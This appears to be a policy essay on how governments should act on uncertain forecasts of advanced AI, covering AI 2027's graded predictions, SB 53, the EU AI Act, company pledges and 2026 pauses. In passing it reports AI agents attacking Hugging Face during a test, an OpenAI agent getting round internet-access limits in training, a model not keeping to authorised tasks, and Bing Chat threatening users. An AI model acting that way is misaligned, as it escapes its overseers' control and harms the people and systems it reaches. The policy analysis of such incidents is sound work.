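In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario. They estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In the scenario, the best system scored 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

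The AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, averaged over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A simple average of the 15 would have given a different result in February, 75 per cent. The authors also admitted that their original graph of time horizons contained an error. Time horizons had grown at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of their April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates.

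The scenario's rapid advance begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and lasts until the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, the advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from 32 to 51 months after publication. The authors deserve credit for making predictions that other people can check. But their predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, and they say one was already true when they published it. A good score on the 2025 predictions is therefore weak evidence about the part of the story that would matter most to a legislature, in which AI improves itself and escapes control.

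In November 2026, a new estimate made the AI 2027 scenario look too slow. Four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that the company's AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. This estimate is newer than Anthropic's own finding that the pace of its research had not lastingly doubled. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's effect on progress five months ahead of AI 2027. Their latest model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November.

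They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. But few people can check the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, saying they were proprietary and could help competitors. An Anthropic co-founder agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

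In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 had projected. Both findings could be right, because METR judged the pace by scores on well-specified tests, while Naam looked at messier work.

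The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in the first months of 2026, when Kokotajlo's median date for a system that could replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. A legislature that had built a law around any one of these dates would soon have had to amend it.

### The case for evidence first

Chen, the legislator who believed in the danger but voted against the licensing bill, could appeal to public justification, the view in political philosophy that the state may coerce people only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. John Rawls thought that citizens debating basic political questions should rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific conclusions. Forecasts about superintelligent AI are very controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable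 people can reject.

This principle supports Chen's argument less than it seems to. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement about extinction and went on building more capable systems. A citizen who never agreed to run that risk could reasonably ask them for a justification too. Public justification is a reason to leave the companies alone only if we have already decided that their work endangers nobody else.

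Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument when they say that a government owes people a better explanation if a policy burdens some of them more than others. Suppose a law bans the open release of the most capable models. Companies that sell access to their own models would lose little and might gain customers. Researchers and small firms that run open models on their own computers would lose a lot, and they could fairly ask for a better justification than a disputed forecast.

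In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science", as quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). But he also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. One of his main objections was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones used for sensitive decisions might be just as dangerous. He wanted better evidence about where the danger was, which is a weaker demand than proof that a disaster was coming.

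Narayanan and Kapoor develop an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, since this is hard to enforce, concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a government can help hospitals and power companies defend their networks against attackers, whichever AI models the attackers use. They also want governments to gather evidence, for instance by protecting whistleblowers and recording AI failures.

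Resilience is good policy in many futures, but it works only if society survives the first serious failure. The argument that AI spreads slowly also gives little reassurance about dangers inside AI companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test, and most used a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### What waiting can cost

David Collingridge described a problem with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, nobody could have foreseen everything that cars would do to cities. By the time the effects were obvious, millions of people lived in places they could not leave without a car. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to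 reverse. His advice counts against both letting companies build a system that nobody could switch off and creating a powerful regulator that nobody could abolish.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report (January 2025), written by about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, describes a related "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave them unprepared or make the danger impossible to deal with. In Collingridge's dilemma governments lose control gradually, whereas here the time between the first clear evidence and the harm might be very short. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely a leap is and how burdensome the early measures are.

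Casper and colleagues argue that policymakers who wait for evidence will also get a biased selection of it. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And a new technology's record can look excellent until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

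Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy to the tobacco industry's tactics. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". A well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies.

Undisclosed interests are a good reason to examine an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also uneven, because by 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and there is no similar evidence for extinction caused by AI. People who said that the evidence for polywater was too weak were right, even though they used much the same words as the tobacco companies.

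The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them document their safety tests. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a rule that manufacturers must print nutrition facts is about process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules immediately, because these produce the missing information. The high standard of evidence proposed in the article they criticise applies only to "highly committal" policy, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

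### Four ways to respond

A government that takes the danger seriously but is unsure about it has at least four options.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost if the fear proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Produce more evidence through reporting and audits | Reason to think companies know things that others need to know | Paperwork and some risk to trade secrets |
| Adopt measures that are useful in most futures | Evidence that they reduce some harm people already face | Small, because the measures have other benefits |
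| Agree on restrictions that begin when tests show a certain capability | A reliable test, and agreement on what its result would mean | Very little, unless a harmless system passes the test |
| Halt development | Good evidence that continuing is dangerous and that a halt would help | Delayed medicines, lost income, and new powers that governments could abuse |

A measure's cost and effectiveness determine how likely the danger has to be to justify it. Suppose that a measure costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and that it would remove a fraction *e* of the risk of a disaster costing *M*. If the disaster has probability *p*, the measure is worth its cost when

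*peM* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*eM*).

Suppose the disaster would cost $100 trillion. Reporting rules that cost $100 million and remove a thousandth of the risk are worthwhile if the disaster's probability is above 0.1 per cent. A halt that costs $2 trillion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the probability is above 4 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a cheap measure can be justified even if it barely reduces the risk. Reporting can also show whether a halt is necessary, an advantage these figures leave out.

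### Laws that produce evidence

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly produces evidence. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill, which lost provisions on safety and liability.

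No disaster prompted the law. Newsom convened a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047, and the new bill drew on their recommendations, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). In a draft of their report, the experts pointed out that people can predict the great harm a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. That is true, but physicists could make the prediction from a well-tested theory, and nobody has such a theory for superintelligent AI. The analogy is strong enough to justify asking companies for information but much too weak to justify closing them.

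AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois. All three cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, and the Illinois law also provides for independent audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws from September 2026 that instead regulate who may audit AI systems, without requiring anyone to commission an audit. Auditors will have to register with the state and may not review their own earlier work.

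Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. In November California recommended more laws, including safety standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

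The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it makes companies reduce risks as well as report them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's first draft in 2021 had no such rules. Lawmakers added them in response to an observed event, the arrival of ChatGPT and similar systems, but some of the dangers the rules cover, such as loss of control, were still forecasts. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission can fine companies for breaking them from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

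The United States has no comparable federal law. In July 2026 two members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding their own rules on reporting and audits. One of them, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

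Opponents of state AI laws rely on forecasts too. An industry group estimates that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The objection that speculation can't justify a law also applies to speculation used to repeal one.

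Voluntary disclosure is weaker. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. The accord followed a summer of incidents, during which some of the same executives issued public warnings.

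Voluntary access let METR's researchers learn things at Anthropic that no outsider knew, but Anthropic decided whether to let them in and what to redact. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a redacted version of their documents and give the authorities the full one, which would protect trade secrets without withholding information from regulators.

### Promises that depend on a measurement

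In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Nothing like superintelligent AI existed at the time, so the promise was a response to a scenario. The company designed it to impose almost no burden unless the scenario began to come true.

Anthropic weakened the promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for this change is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones may build the dangerous system first. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, so such promises would fail when people most need them. A law that applied the same trigger to every company would avoid this problem within one country, though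 not between countries.

OpenAI's policy shows that a trigger can still have an effect. In September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. But OpenAI itself chose the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and decided how to respond. A sceptic would have little reason to rely on the result unless an outside body at least judged whether the model had crossed the threshold.

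Triggers also depend on good tests. METR says its time-horizon measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so a rule that took effect when a model's time horizon reached 100 hours could not work until someone built a better test. Legislators could order that test now, whatever they think of the danger.

### Pauses and halts

The pauses of 2026 were responses to events that had already happened. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and tool use for its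 most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

These pauses needed little evidence beyond the incidents, because they were narrow and the companies could end them at any time. A general halt is much harder to justify. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think a superhuman AI researcher is probably coming in 2027 and companies are not on track to make it safe. Their biggest reason for the 2027 forecast is the METR report. A legislature that banned training on that basis would be relying on evidence that Anthropic has not let the public see. It would make more sense to first order Anthropic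 to show officials the full report.

Lau and colleagues describe a business leaders' group's proposal to give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. This is a triggered measure, since the power imposes little burden until someone uses it. But it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during testing. A power meant to prevent loss of control would also have to cover training and internal use.

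| Measure | Main kind of response | What prompted it | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Producing evidence | Forecast dangers | Further laws recommended, November 2026 |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Producing evidence and reducing risks | ChatGPT's release, together with forecast dangers | Fines possible from August 2026 |
| Illinois's audit law | Producing evidence | Forecast dangers | Enacted |
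| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Incidents and executives' warnings preceded it | Signed September 2026 |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Triggered commitment | Forecast dangers | Weakened February 2026 |
| Company pauses | Temporary, partial halts | Incidents | OpenAI's widest pause announced September 2026 |

Forecasts have so far led to laws that mainly require companies to disclose information, and only actual incidents have made anyone stop. A cautious government would match its measures to its evidence in roughly this way. The approach works as long as people can recover from the first serious incident, as they could from those of 2026.
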